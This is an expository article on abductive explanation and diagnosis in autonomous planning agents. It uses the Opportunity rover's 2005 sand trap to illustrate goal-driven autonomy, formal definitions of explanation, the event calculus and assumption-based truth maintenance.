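# Abductive explanation of anomalies in autonomous agents

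## Why an agent explains a surprise before choosing a goal

In abductive explanation, an autonomous agent works out what unseen cause could have produced an observation it did not predict. These agents are programs that control a vehicle, a spacecraft or a simulated character, and they plan their actions from a formal model of their world. Researchers call an observation that contradicts the agent's prediction an anomaly, a discrepancy or a surprise. The agent can respond by planning again for the same goal, or it can first work out what happened and use the explanation to choose which goal to pursue next.

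People did this kind of reasoning on behalf of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity in 2005. On 26 April, the rover was about 40 metres into a planned 90-metre drive when its wheels began to slip. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's release *Rover Team Tests Mars Moves on Earth*, the wheels kept turning far enough to cover the remaining distance, but the rover barely moved. It stopped only after a turn at the end of the drive, when its software detected that the turn had gone wrong. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, reports that the wheels had rotated far enough to travel 50 metres, but the churned-up tracks were only 2 metres long. During a "blind" drive like this one, the rover estimated its position largely by counting wheel rotations, so it overestimated how far it had travelled.

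The rover's sensors could not have revealed the danger. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007) state in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that the rovers could not detect sandy, high-slip ground in advance, and that images sometimes gave human drivers no clue either. Opportunity's twin, Spirit, once made no progress on a 16-degree slope, then slipped only 20% on a steeper slope a few metres further on that looked the same.

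The operators concluded that the wheels had dug into unusually loose soil. SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Rover Status Report 6 May 2005* (2005) says the team was trying to work out why the rover had dug itself in, how best to get it out, and what precautions later drives needed. Engineers on Earth built a copy of the dune from sand they had on hand, and a test rover drove out of it easily, even when belly-deep. That sand gave better traction than the Martian material seemed to, so they mixed more than two tons of play sand, diatomaceous earth and clay powder, and checked that the mixture stuck to the test wheels as the soil did in pictures from Mars.

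The escape plan that came out of these tests made sense only if loose soil was the explanation. *NASA's Rovers Continue Martian Missions* (Baalke, 2005), which passes on a NASA release, reports that by 24 May Opportunity had advanced 11 inches on wheel rotation that would have carried it 157 feet without slippage. That was progress for a rover in soft sand, and the team kept going. JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars* reports that the wheels turned through 192 metres of rotation before the rover advanced its first metre. It reached firmer ground on 4 June.

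A mechanical fault would have called for a different response, and one was plausible on this rover. Its right-front steering motor had stalled thirteen Martian days before the sand trap (SpaceRef, *NASA Mars Rover Status Report 18 April 2005*, 2005). The team ran diagnostic tests on the motor and then drove the rover without it. The rover had covered about 110 metres this way by the time of the status report in *Mars Exploration Rover Update* (Baalke, 2005).

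Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012) open *DISCOVERHISTORY* with the Opportunity case because they want a program to do what the operators did. Their algorithm, DiscoverHistory, searches for a history of hidden facts and unseen events that fits what the agent observed. The practical motive is the distance between agents and their operators. A radio signal takes 8 to 42 minutes to reach Mars and return, and the rovers typically received commands once a day. Underwater vehicles can be out of contact for weeks.

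### The vocabulary of planning

A planner is a program that takes a description of the current state of the world, a goal, and a domain model, and returns a sequence of actions that should lead from that state to the goal. The domain model lists which actions and events can occur, under what conditions, and with what effects. For example, "drive east" might require a charged battery and move the rover one location east.

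Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, writes the model as a tuple (*S*, *A*, *E*, γ), where *S* is the set of possible states, *A* the agent's actions, *E* the exogenous events, and γ a transition function:

γ: *S* × (*A* ∪ *E*) → 2<sup>*S*</sup>

The function takes a state and one action or event, and returns the set of states that could follow. The planner uses this model to produce a plan ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ and a list of expectations ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩. The expectation χᵢ is the agent's prediction of the state of the world after action *a*ᵢ. In a simple agent, this prediction is a single state, but Aha allows a probability distribution over several.

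An exogenous event is a change that the agent did not choose to bring about, such as a gust of wind. A rover sinking into a sand pit also counts, even though its own driving caused it, because sinking follows automatically from driving onto the wrong spot and is not an action a planner can select. Molineaux and colleagues treat all exogenous events as consequences that occur whenever their conditions hold. In their formalism, events are never random, and an agent fails to foresee one only because it lacks some fact.

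Agents lack facts because their worlds are partially observable: their sensors report only part of the state. For example, a rover may not be able to sense whether a pit lies under it. The planner still has to assume something, and it usually assumes there is no pit. The agent's expectations then depend on that assumption, so an anomaly is often the first sign that it was false. The domain model may also be wrong, and Aha explicitly does not assume that it is complete or correct.

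### A rover that stays where it is

Suppose a rover at location L0 receives an order to drive to location L1. Its expected location after the drive is L1, but the next observation shows it at L0. Either a sand pit at L0 or a failed drive motor would explain this, but no sensor directly detects either one.

If the cause is a pit, the rover needs to dig itself out, but if the cause is the motor, digging wastes energy and the rover needs repair. Molineaux and colleagues simulate both hazards, though in separate worlds. Their rovers run into hidden pits and can use a lot of energy to dig themselves out, while their satellites have motor malfunctions that delay a turn.

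If the rover only replans, it will try again to drive to L1, because a planner given the same goal, location and defaults (firm ground, working motor) will return the same action. To get a different plan, the agent has to change the planner's input, and the observation alone is not enough to determine what to change.

Better sensors would reduce the problem. The real rovers could halt when a motor drew more than a set current, which can reveal some motor trouble without any inference. The example concerns the remaining cases, where everything the agent can sense is compatible with both causes.

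### Abduction as a form of inference

The step from "the rover did not move" to "the rover is in a pit" is an abduction. Three statements about the rover show how it differs from the two more familiar kinds of inference:

- Rule: a rover in a pit does not move when it receives an order to drive.
- Case: this rover is in a pit.
- Result: this rover did not move when it received an order to drive.

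Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, which must be true if the premises are. Induction goes from observed cases and results to the rule. For example, someone watches twenty rovers enter pits, sees that none of them moves, and infers that rovers in pits don't move. Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out this division in 1878, using beans drawn from a bag, and later gave abduction its name.

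The abductive step is not a valid proof, since a rover with a dead motor would have produced the same result. The hypothesis can be wrong even when the rule and the observation are both right, so an agent that acts on it must be able to withdraw it later. The agent is also limited to explanations its rules can produce, so a rover whose domain model contains no pits cannot arrive at the pit hypothesis.

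An agent uses the same rules for prediction and explanation, but in opposite directions. It predicts by running the domain model forward from what it believes, and it explains an anomaly by working out what would have to be true for the model to yield the observation. Molineaux and colleagues describe explanation as an inversion of planning and see a practical benefit, since experts need to write only one domain model for both.

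Several hypotheses usually remain that could explain a surprise. In a workshop paper collected in *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated car whose brakes do not have their usual effect on ice. Brakes may fail to work on ice in general, or this car's brakes may have just broken. They appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler hypothesis, but acknowledge that their agent does not compare the quality of rival explanations.

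### The goal-driven autonomy cycle

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, made explanation a fixed step in an agent's decision-making. They presented goal-driven autonomy, a framework for agents that reason about their own goals, and an agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which they tested in a Navy training simulation. The framework specifies the inputs and outputs of its four steps, and the designer chooses the algorithms. The table follows Aha's account, with *s*ᵢ for the state before the action and *s*ᵢ₊₁ for the state after it.

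| Step | Receives | Passes on | In the rover example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the anomaly | the observation after action *a*ᵢ; the expectation χᵢ | the anomaly *d*, if the two conflict | expectation: at L1; observation: at L0 |
| Explain it | *d*, *s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁ | an explanation *e* | there is a pit at L0 |
| Formulate a goal | *d*, *e*, *s*ᵢ₊₁ | a new goal *g*′ | be out of the pit |
| Manage goals | *g*′; the goals already pending | the goal that the planner works on next | get out first; keep the drive to L1 pending |

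Detecting an anomaly requires deciding how large a mismatch counts as one. After the sand trap, Opportunity's drivers divided blind drives over sand into segments, at first of 5 metres, and ended each segment with a slip check. The rover drove a short step and compared camera images to measure how far it had moved. Mars Daily's *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that in October 2005 one check measured 44.5% slip, above the 40% limit, and the rover stopped a planned 45-metre drive after the first segment. The right limit depends on the terrain. In early tests of a related check for driving on slopes, Biesiadecki and colleagues found a 40% limit too sensitive, and they later raised it so that the rover halted only when it was making almost no progress.

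A slip check stops the rover whatever the cause of the slip. Maimone and colleagues credit these checks with letting a drive resume one Martian day later, whereas leaving the 2005 sand trap had taken 39. But once stopped, the rover waits for people on Earth to look at the pictures and decide what to do. An agent without operators has to make that decision itself, using its explanation of the slip.

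Goal formulation takes the explanation *e* as input, along with the anomaly *d* and the new state. In the rover example, a pit and a motor fault produce the same anomaly and the same visible state. Without *e*, any fixed rule for formulating goals must return the same goal in both situations, so the rover will either dig when it needs repair or call for repair when it needs to dig.

The argument applies only where the possible causes call for different goals. Bobrow and colleagues' simulated car was right to act before explaining. When it lost traction in a turn, the software suspended the goal of following the route and switched to its standing safety goals, although it had not yet classed ice as a threat. The car steered in the direction it was moving, braked, missed the turn and stopped beyond the ice. With this mechanism switched off, the software kept turning the wheel further, and the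 car hit a building. The software searched for a cause afterwards, identified the ice as the new element in the situation, and steered the car around the next patch. The explanation could wait because stopping safely was the right response to almost any cause of lost traction. An agent that must choose between digging and repair has no such shared response. Researchers still dispute whether an agent needs an explicit explanation step even in such cases.

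In goal management, the agent decides what to do with its old goal. A rover in a pit can put the drive to L1 on hold and return to it once it is free, but a rover with a dead motor may have to give the drive up. Aha grants that a complete table assigning a goal to every situation would reduce the task to retrieval, but considers it infeasible to provide one in rich environments. Even with such a table, the agent would need explanation if the entries depended on hidden facts, because it would first have to infer which entry applied.

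### Explanations for the agent's own use

In goal-driven autonomy, an explanation accounts for why the world did not turn out as the agent predicted. The agent itself uses the explanation, and no person needs to read it. In much of artificial intelligence, by contrast, "explanation" means an account of a system's behaviour for a human user, such as why a program refused a loan or why a rover began to dig. In Molineaux and colleagues' agent, an explanation is a data structure that records observations, actions and supposed events in a partial order. When the agent revises an explanation, it works out which facts now hold according to the revised history, and the planner uses those facts as its new starting state.

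An explanation for a user succeeds if the person understands it and can judge whether to rely on the system, whereas an explanation for the agent's own use succeeds if the predictions and goals that follow from it turn out well. The user's version can leave out most of the detail. The same explanation can sometimes help both, since "there is a pit at L0" largely answers an operator who asks why the rover is digging. But telling the operator about the pit won't free the rover if its planner still assumes firm ground.

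## What counts as an explanation

An agent must decide which hypotheses count as explanations before its planner can use one. Researchers have proposed several tests, which differ in how closely a hypothesis must be linked to the observation and in whether the hypothesis describes the present state of the world or the events that led to it.

### Hypotheses that entail the observation

Much research on abduction uses a definition with two conditions. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, state it for a theory *T*, an observation *O*, and a set *A* of abducibles, the statements that the agent may assume without proof. A subset *E* of *A* explains *O* if:

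- *T* ∪ *E* ⊨ *O*
- *T* ∪ *E* is consistent

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that *O* must be true whenever everything in *T* and *E* is true. Consistency means that everything in *T* and *E* can be true together.

For the stuck rover, *T* contains the fact that the rover received an order to drive from L0 to L1, along with three rules:

- If the ground is firm and the motor works, the rover ends up at L1.
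- If the rover is in a pit, it stays at L0.
- If the motor is dead, it stays at L0.

The abducibles are "the rover is in a pit" and "the motor is dead". Adding either or both to *T* entails that the rover is at L0, so the definition accepts three explanations. The consistency condition matters because contradictory statements entail everything in classical logic. If *T* also contained a test result showing that the motor works, then without the condition, a dead motor would count as an explanation for any observation.

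The choice of abducibles determines how far back an explanation goes. Tudor and colleagues generally use statements that are not the conclusion of any rule in *T*. If the rover's theory had a rule that overheating kills the motor, the agent would assume overheating and derive the dead motor from it.

An explanation of this kind gives a present cause, which is enough for the agent to choose between digging and repair. It does not have to include when the motor failed or what else changed at the time.

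Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, argue that requiring an explanation to entail the observation is too strict. A running sprinkler is a good explanation for wet grass, even though a tarpaulin could have kept the grass dry. Loose soil likewise explains a stuck rover, even though a rover can escape it, as Opportunity eventually did. Listing every exception in a rule would be impractical. The definition also provides no way to prefer a likely explanation, such as a sprinkler, to an unlikely one, such as an exploding tanker truck.

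Their other objection is that the agent would be unable to explain anomalies, because these conflict with its expectations. If *T* includes "the ground at L0 is firm" and "the motor works", it entails that the rover will reach L1, and no added hypothesis can entail the opposite without contradicting *T*. Boutilier and Becher therefore define explanation through belief revision: *A* explains *B* if coming to believe *A* would be enough to make the agent believe *B*. The agent may give up beliefs that conflict with *A*, such as the belief that the ground is firm.

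### Hypotheses that do not contradict the observation

Engineers often know how a device should work but have no list of the ways it can fail. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave a definition for this situation. It uses a system description SD, a set of components, and an observation OBS. The statement AB(*c*) means that component *c* is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which the following is consistent:

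SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(*c*) : *c* ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(*c*) : *c* ∉ Δ}

The observation is consistent with the components in Δ being faulty and all the others working. "Minimal" means that no smaller set contained in Δ also meets this condition.

In the rover example, the components are the motor, the ground and the camera. The system description needs only the rule that if the motor and the ground are normal, an order to drive takes the rover to L1. The rover is at L0, so they cannot both be normal. Blaming either the motor or the ground alone removes the contradiction. Blaming only the camera does not, and blaming both the motor and the ground is more than the observation requires. The diagnoses are therefore {motor} and {ground}.

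Both pass Reiter's test and fail the entailment test. The description contains no rule about what an abnormal motor does, so "the motor is abnormal" does not entail that the rover stayed at L0. The description also allows the rover to have crept halfway or even reached L1. In Boutilier and Becher's terms, a diagnosis may either "entail or excuse" what the agent observed, and here the diagnosis only excuses the observation.

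Reiter's own example, a full adder, works the same way. A full adder is a circuit that adds three binary digits. Reiter's has two exclusive-or gates (X₁ and X₂), two and-gates (A₁ and A₂) and an or-gate (O₁). With inputs 1, 0 and 1, the sum output should be 0 and the carry output 1, but the circuit produces 1 and 0. Reiter's definition yields three diagnoses: {X₁}, {X₂, O₁} and {X₂, A₂}. If X₁ is faulty and outputs 0 where it should output 1, both wrong results follow. However, the diagnosis {X₁} includes only the fault, not the value the gate produced.

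Reiter computes diagnoses from conflict sets, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. In the adder, the wrong sum means that X₁ and X₂ cannot both be working. The wrong carry means that X₁, A₂ and O₁ cannot all be working. A diagnosis is a minimal set that includes at least one member of every conflict set. X₁ belongs to both conflict sets, so it is a diagnosis by itself. Any diagnosis without X₁ needs X₂ and either A₂ or O₁.

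The consistency test lets an agent locate a faulty part even if nobody anticipated the fault, but it can also accept a fault that could not have had the observed effect. If the rover turned up on the far side of a ridge, {motor} would still pass, because no rule limits what an abnormal motor can do. In Reiter's framework, designers can add such limits by listing the ways a component can fail. With a rule that an abnormal motor never moves the rover, {motor} would entail the observation at L0, and the agent could no longer use it to explain the trip over the ridge.

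A technician often needs to know only the set of faults to repair a circuit, since repairing it means replacing parts. A set of faults is less useful to the rover, because "the ground is abnormal" could mean that the wheels have sunk or that they are resting against a rock, and each would require a different manoeuvre.

### Sequences of unseen events

Sometimes the right repair depends on what happened. McIlraith, in *Incorporating Action into Diagnostic Problem Solving*, gives the example of a television that has stopped working. If someone dropped it, many of its parts may be broken. McIlraith therefore introduces explanatory diagnosis, in which the explanation is a sequence of actions or events.

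The definition uses the situation calculus, a logic in which do(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that results when action *a* occurs in situation *s*. The starting situation is *S*₀. Given a system description SD and a history *H* of what was true at the start, a sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ explains an observation if SD and *H* together entail that:

- the observation is true in the situation that results from performing the sequence in *S*₀
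- each action in the sequence is possible when its turn comes

McIlraith illustrates this with a flashlight that starts out switched on, with its battery, bulb and connection working. Later it gives no light. Five single events would explain this: someone turned it off, opened it, dropped it, soaked it in water or crushed the bulb. The agent can use tests to distinguish between these explanations because they have different consequences. For example, soaking the flashlight ruins the battery, while dropping it ruins the bulb. Turning it off damages nothing, so a method that considers only faulty components would miss that explanation. Infinitely many longer sequences of actions also satisfy the definition, but McIlraith excludes those that contain unnecessary actions.

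In the rover example, "the motor failed, then the rover received the order to drive" is an explanatory diagnosis. It includes the sequence of events, which "the motor is dead" leaves out. If the rover drove to L0 under its own power, the motor must have failed after that drive.

The pit is harder to account for because no recent event created it. The agent could suppose that the rover sank, but sinking requires a pit, and *H* does not entail that there is one, so the sequence fails the second condition. To explain the anomaly, the agent would have to assume both an event and a hidden fact about the starting situation. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) treats reasoning about events and uncertain states together as a more complex problem than looking for the event alone.

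For the simpler problem, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use a test that does not require the event to guarantee the observation. Let *b* be the set of states the agent considers possible before the event, and *b*′ the set it considers possible afterwards. An event α qualifies if *b*′ ⊆ prog(*b*, α), where prog(*b*, α) contains every state that could result from α. Suppose that driving through loose soil sometimes succeeds and sometimes leaves the rover at its starting point, L0. Such a drive does not entail that the rover is at L0, so it fails McIlraith's first condition, but it passes this test because L0 is one of the possible results.

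Finding an explanatory diagnosis is much like planning, with the observed state in place of the goal and unseen events in place of the agent's future actions. Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2010), in *Diagnosis as Planning Revisited*, proved a formal correspondence between the two problems. Their initial experiments suggested that planning software can generate diagnoses efficiently. An agent that already has a planner may therefore be able to find explanations with the same kind of search.

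Habering, Hofmann and Lakemeyer applied explanatory diagnosis to a mobile robot, assuming that most of its failures come from hardware. They modelled the robot's components as state machines and wrote variants of its actions for different faults, so a history can contain a drive action with a failed motor in place of a normal one. If the robot were in a sand pit, the same assumption would direct the search towards the motor and away from the pit.

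### Unobserved events in a faulty circuit

Balduccini and Gelfond (2003), in *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, designed an agent that operates a device, explains its malfunctions by unobserved exogenous events, and then tests and repairs it. They credit a 1998 paper by McIlraith with the first clear statement of this kind of explanation. They started from *Formulating diagnostic problem solving using an action language with narratives and sensing*, in which Baral, McIlraith and Son extended diagnosis to cover actions and events that may have occurred over time.

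Their example is a circuit with two switches, a relay and a bulb. When the agent closes the first switch, the relay should close the second, which lights the bulb. Two exogenous events can cause damage. A break ruins the bulb, while a power surge ruins the relay, and also the bulb if it has no surge protection. At time 0 the relay and the bulb work, the bulb is protected, and the agent closes the first switch. At time 1 the bulb is dark.

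The agent keeps an execution history Γ and compares it with its new observations *O*. If Γ is consistent with the domain model but Γ ∪ *O* is not, there is an anomaly, which Balduccini and Gelfond call a symptom. An explanation *E* is a set of exogenous events, each with a time in the past, that makes Γ ∪ *O* ∪ *E* consistent with the model. A candidate diagnosis consists of *E* and the components that its events could have damaged.

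The agent finds candidates by answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which some rules generate possible solutions and others eliminate the wrong ones. One rule lets every exogenous event either occur or not occur at each past time step. Another eliminates any combination that contradicts an observation. The circuit has two possible events and one time step, so there are four combinations:

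| Events at time 0 | Damaged parts | Predicted state of the bulb | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | lit | eliminated |
| break | bulb | dark | candidate |
| surge | relay | dark | candidate |
| break and surge | bulb and relay | dark | candidate |

The number of combinations grows quickly. Two events and ten time steps give 2²⁰, or more than a million. Balduccini and Gelfond narrow the search by leaving out events irrelevant to the symptom, which loses no useful candidates. The agent can also consider only recent events, or only a few events at a time, but it may then miss the right explanation and have to widen the search.

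The agent next checks whether the supposedly damaged parts are faulty. In another version of the example, the bulb has no protection, so a surge would ruin both the relay and the bulb. If the program proposes a surge first, the agent tests the relay. If the relay works, the agent adds this result to its observations and searches again, and the program proposes a break, which a test of the bulb can confirm. If every candidate fails, Balduccini and Gelfond advise the agent or its designers to look for an error in the model.

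Even a confirmed diagnosis can be wrong about the cause. Suppose the program first proposes that the bulb broke, and the agent finds the bulb faulty and has it repaired. The bulb stays dark because a surge had ruined both the bulb and the relay. The agent correctly identified a faulty part but assumed the wrong event, and discovered the mistake only when the repair failed.

Balduccini and Gelfond's definition requires only that an explanation be consistent with the observations. In the circuit, any combination of events that is consistent with the dark bulb also entails it, because the agent knows the full starting state and each combination leads to exactly one outcome.

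The case is different if a rover does not know whether there is a pit at L0. If its history leaves the question open, staying at L0 is consistent with that history, because there may have been a pit all along. Staying there is then not a symptom under the definition, and the rover looks for no explanation. If the history instead contains an observation that there is no pit, staying at L0 is a symptom, but adding unseen events cannot overturn the observation. The rover in the example had only assumed that the ground was firm. To detect a symptom and then explain it by a pit, it needs a kind of statement that it can use for predictions and later withdraw.

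### Why a fact holds and why an event occurred

The event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, places events on an explicit timeline. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) gives its core predicates:

- holds_at(*F*, *T*): fact *F* is true at time *T*
- initially(*F*): *F* is true at the start
- initiates(*O*, *T*, *F*): event *O* at time *T* makes *F* true
- terminates(*O*, *T*, *F*): event *O* at time *T* makes *F* false

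In the event calculus, a fact persists until some event terminates it. Ordinarily, the agent starts from a list of events and derives what is true at each time. In Shanahan's abductive version, it starts from a fact and looks for events that would have made it true. If the rover's motor is dead at time 5, the agent might infer a burn-out at some time *t* before 5. It need not decide the order of events that do not affect one another, so the resulting history is partially ordered.

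*Constraint-driven abductive explanations as a mechanism for reflective normative reasoning* (Lloyd and Lewis, 2026) adapts Shanahan's example of a chemical plant. The plant is safe when its tank is empty and its temperature is low. Turning off the boiler or opening a valve makes the pressure normal, and someone can then drain the tank. When asked why the plant is safe, the program returns two histories, one with the boiler and one with the valve. Shanahan's version could explain why the tank was empty, but not the draining itself.

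Lloyd and Lewis added preconditions, which designers can give to an event. A precondition may be a fact or an earlier event, and the program tries to account for an event's preconditions before it adds the event to the history. In their extended example, workers celebrate when the plant is safe and sleep after celebrating. When asked why the workers slept, the program returns four explanations. Two contain a full history of how the plant became safe, one contains only the celebration, and one contains no earlier event.

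The cause of an event can matter to an agent as much as the event itself. If a jammed wheel caused a rover's motor to burn out, a replacement motor may burn out too. The agent could not predict this from an explanation that identifies only the burn-out.

Lloyd and Lewis deliberately keep explanations with no earlier cause, because people may act for reasons that an observer cannot see. Their main application is explaining to an agent why it was sanctioned. In their example, residents are expected to bring in their bins after the rubbish collection. The program can explain a sanction by a history in which the resident put the bin out and the collection took place, or return the sanction with no justification. The first history doesn't include the resident's failure to bring the bin in, because it lists only events that occurred.

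Some event calculus programs also list events that must not occur. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes a query about how water could reach a level of 12 at time 14. Part of the answer is that nobody turns the tap on between times 0 and 5. For the rover, a similar condition would be that nobody repaired the motor between the burn-out and the order to drive.

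The evidence for Lloyd and Lewis's extension consists of small worked examples with one agent and complete information. Their program does not choose among the explanations it finds or add one to the agent's beliefs. If it finds none, it cannot revise its rules.

### Events that may occur and events that must

These formalisms also differ in what they allow when an event's conditions hold. In Balduccini and Gelfond's circuit, a surge may occur at any time step, and the program allows for histories with and without one. Lloyd and Lewis's workers may celebrate when the plant is safe, but they don't have to. The 2021 work on the water tank lets a designer explicitly declare that opening the tap at time 5 is possible but not necessary.

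Some events must occur once their conditions hold. *An Event Calculus Production Rule System* (2015) separates the record of actions from "trigger axioms", which state the conditions under which an event occurs. Lloyd and Lewis could have written a trigger axiom under which a safe plant always leads to a celebration, but they chose preconditions because rules that derive events had left their earlier system incomplete.

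The choice affects which explanations remain possible. Suppose the rover drove across L0 yesterday without trouble, and pits do not appear overnight. If a rover must sink whenever it drives onto a pit, yesterday's crossing rules out a pit at L0 and leaves the motor as the explanation. If the rover might not sink, a pit remains possible. An event that did not occur is therefore evidence against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis would have made that event unavoidable.

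An explanation must also account for the compulsory events that its assumptions trigger. Suppose a motor burn-out always trips a breaker that switches off the camera. An agent that assumes a burn-out must then include the loss of the camera in its history, and if the camera still works, the explanation fails. If a burn-out may or may not trip the breaker, the agent can leave out the trip and keep the burn-out.

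This gives the agent more ways to reject a wrong explanation, but it depends on designers stating the conditions of each event correctly. If rovers sometimes cross pits safely and the domain model doesn't allow for this, yesterday's safe crossing will lead the agent to reject the true cause. Optional events avoid this mistake, but they let the agent blame a surge at any time without explaining why the surge happened.

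All exogenous events in DiscoverHistory are compulsory, so an agent using it cannot explain the stuck rover by supposing that the rover happened to sink. The agent has to assume a hidden fact, such as a pit at L0, that made sinking unavoidable.

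## Assumptions about facts the agent cannot observe

A rover that assumes there is a pit at L0 will draw further conclusions, such as that its wheels have sunk and that digging will help. If it later drops the assumption, it must also drop the conclusions that have no other support. To do this, it needs a record of which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

A truth maintenance system is a program that keeps such a record. It works alongside a problem solver, which applies the rules of the domain to draw inferences. The problem solver passes on each inference, and the truth maintenance system works out which statements the agent can believe.

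In an early and influential design by Doyle, every statement was either believed or not believed. The believed statements had to be consistent, so the program could work with only one combination of assumptions at a time. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, calls this the single-state problem. A program that assumed the pit could not consider the motor fault alongside it, and could not switch efficiently between the two. De Kleer had run into this limit with software for finding faults in electronic circuits, which needed to work with contradictory hypotheses at once. He solved it by recording, for each statement, the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

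### Labels and nogoods

De Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, or ATMS, uses these terms:

- A **node** represents a statement, such as "the rover did not move".
- An **assumption** is a node that the problem solver supposes to be true without deriving it.
- A **justification** records one inference, written *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ ⇒ *n*. If all the nodes on the left hold, so does *n*.
- An **environment** is a set of assumptions.
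- A **nogood** is an environment that leads to a contradiction.
- The **label** of a node lists the smallest consistent environments from which the node follows.

Let *J* be all the justifications so far. The system keeps the label of every node *n* in a form that meets four conditions:

- Soundness: *n* follows from *J* and any environment in the label.
- Consistency: no environment in the label is a nogood.
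- Completeness: every consistent environment from which *n* follows contains an environment in the label.
- Minimality: no environment in the label contains another.

For the stuck rover, the problem solver creates the assumptions "pit" and "motor fault", and reports that either would keep the rover from moving. The rover then tests its motor, and the reading shows that the motor is sound. The problem solver enters "motor sound" as a premise, which is a node that holds without any assumptions. It also reports that "motor fault" and "motor sound" contradict each other. The label changes as follows:

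| The problem solver adds | Label of "did not move" | Nogoods |
|---|---|---|
| pit ⇒ did not move | {pit} | none |
| motor fault ⇒ did not move | {pit}, {motor fault} | none |
| motor sound; motor fault, motor sound ⇒ contradiction | {pit} | {motor fault} |

After the second step, "did not move" also follows from {pit, motor fault}, but the label omits this environment because a smaller one is enough. In the third step, the contradiction depends only on the assumption "motor fault", so {motor fault} becomes a nogood. The system then removes every environment that contains "motor fault" from all labels.

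The ATMS performs only deduction. It derives "did not move" from each assumption, and the agent makes the abductive step by reading the label backward, from the result to its possible causes. This works only if the node represents a result that the model predicts, separate from the observation. If the problem solver entered the observed failure to move as a premise, the node's label would contain only the empty environment. The ATMS keeps only minimal environments, and every other environment is a superset of the empty one, so it would remove both causes from the label.

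Ruling out the motor fault does not prove there is a pit, because the problem solver supplied only two assumptions and a rock wedged under the rover would produce the same observations. De Kleer acknowledges that the problem solver or its designer can find it difficult to decide which assumptions to create.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

The motor reading could also be wrong. Withdrawing a premise that has produced a nogood takes a lot of computation, because the system may have to restore more specific nogoods that it discarded and recheck every label. To avoid this, De Kleer attaches an extra assumption to any inference that the agent may need to withdraw.

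In the rover example, the problem solver can make "motor sound" depend on the assumption "sensor works". The nogood is then {motor fault, sensor works}, and the label of "did not move" keeps both {pit} and {motor fault}. While the agent trusts the sensor, it cannot assume a motor fault, so the pit is the only explanation. If the agent learns that the sensor is broken, it can again consider a motor fault without repeating any inference.

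Designers also have to decide what time an assumption refers to. The ATMS treats "motor fault" as a symbol with no internal meaning, so if the assumption doesn't include the day, a reading that shows the motor working on Monday will also rule out a fault on Friday.

### Combining uncertain statements

When a conclusion depends on several uncertain statements, the ATMS combines their labels. In one of de Kleer's examples, the problem solver derives *y* = 0 from *x* + *y* = 1 and *x* = 1. There are five assumptions, A to E, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. The system takes one environment from each label and forms their union, for every possible pair:

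| Supports *x* + *y* = 1 | Supports *x* = 1 | Union | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | kept |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | removed: contains the nogood {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | removed: contains {A, B, C} |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | kept |

The label of *y* = 0 is therefore {A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}. If this differs from the node's previous label, the system then updates every node that depends on the node.

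To find out whether *y* = 0 holds under a set of assumptions, the agent only has to check whether the set contains one of these two environments. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, lists rapid switching between assumption sets and the ability to explore "what if" questions among the design's advantages.

A contradiction also has more limited effects than in classical logic, where it entails every statement. Suppose *b* follows from assumption A, *d* from assumption C, and *e* from A and C together. If *b* and *d* turn out to contradict each other, {A, C} becomes a nogood and *e* loses its only support, but the agent can still use *b* under A and *d* under C.

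Nogoods are closely related to the conflict sets in Reiter's theory of diagnosis. If the stuck rover's assumptions are "firm ground" and "working motor", then {firm ground, working motor} is both a nogood and a conflict set. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presents the General Diagnostic Engine, which looks for faults by comparing a device's behaviour with the behaviour that a model of its components predicts. The engine uses an ATMS to track its hypotheses.

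Explicit assumptions can also help a program choose its next test. De Kleer's earlier circuit troubleshooter looked for the measurement that would provide the most information about its unverified assumptions. For the rover, a motor test is useful because its result could eliminate one of the two explanations.

### How labels grow

With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, but De Kleer considered the ATMS practical with 1,000 assumptions because it never lists all the environments. A rover with a map of 1,000 locations might have a pit assumption for each one, but a pit at another location does not explain why the rover is stuck at L0, so that assumption never enters the label for being stuck there. Finding a small nogood also rules out every larger environment that contains it, so the system never has to examine those.

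De Kleer argued that it is hard to make the system consider all 2ⁿ environments unless the problem has that many solutions or takes that much work to set up. But an agent that operates for a long time can accumulate many solutions. Suppose a rover drives ten legs and finishes each one late, and that each delay could have come from a pit on that leg or from a temporary motor stall. The label for a single late leg contains two environments. The label for "late on all ten legs" contains one for every combination of causes, which is 2¹⁰ or 1,024, and for twenty late legs the count is 1,048,576. None of these environments contains another, so discarding non-minimal environments does not shorten the label.

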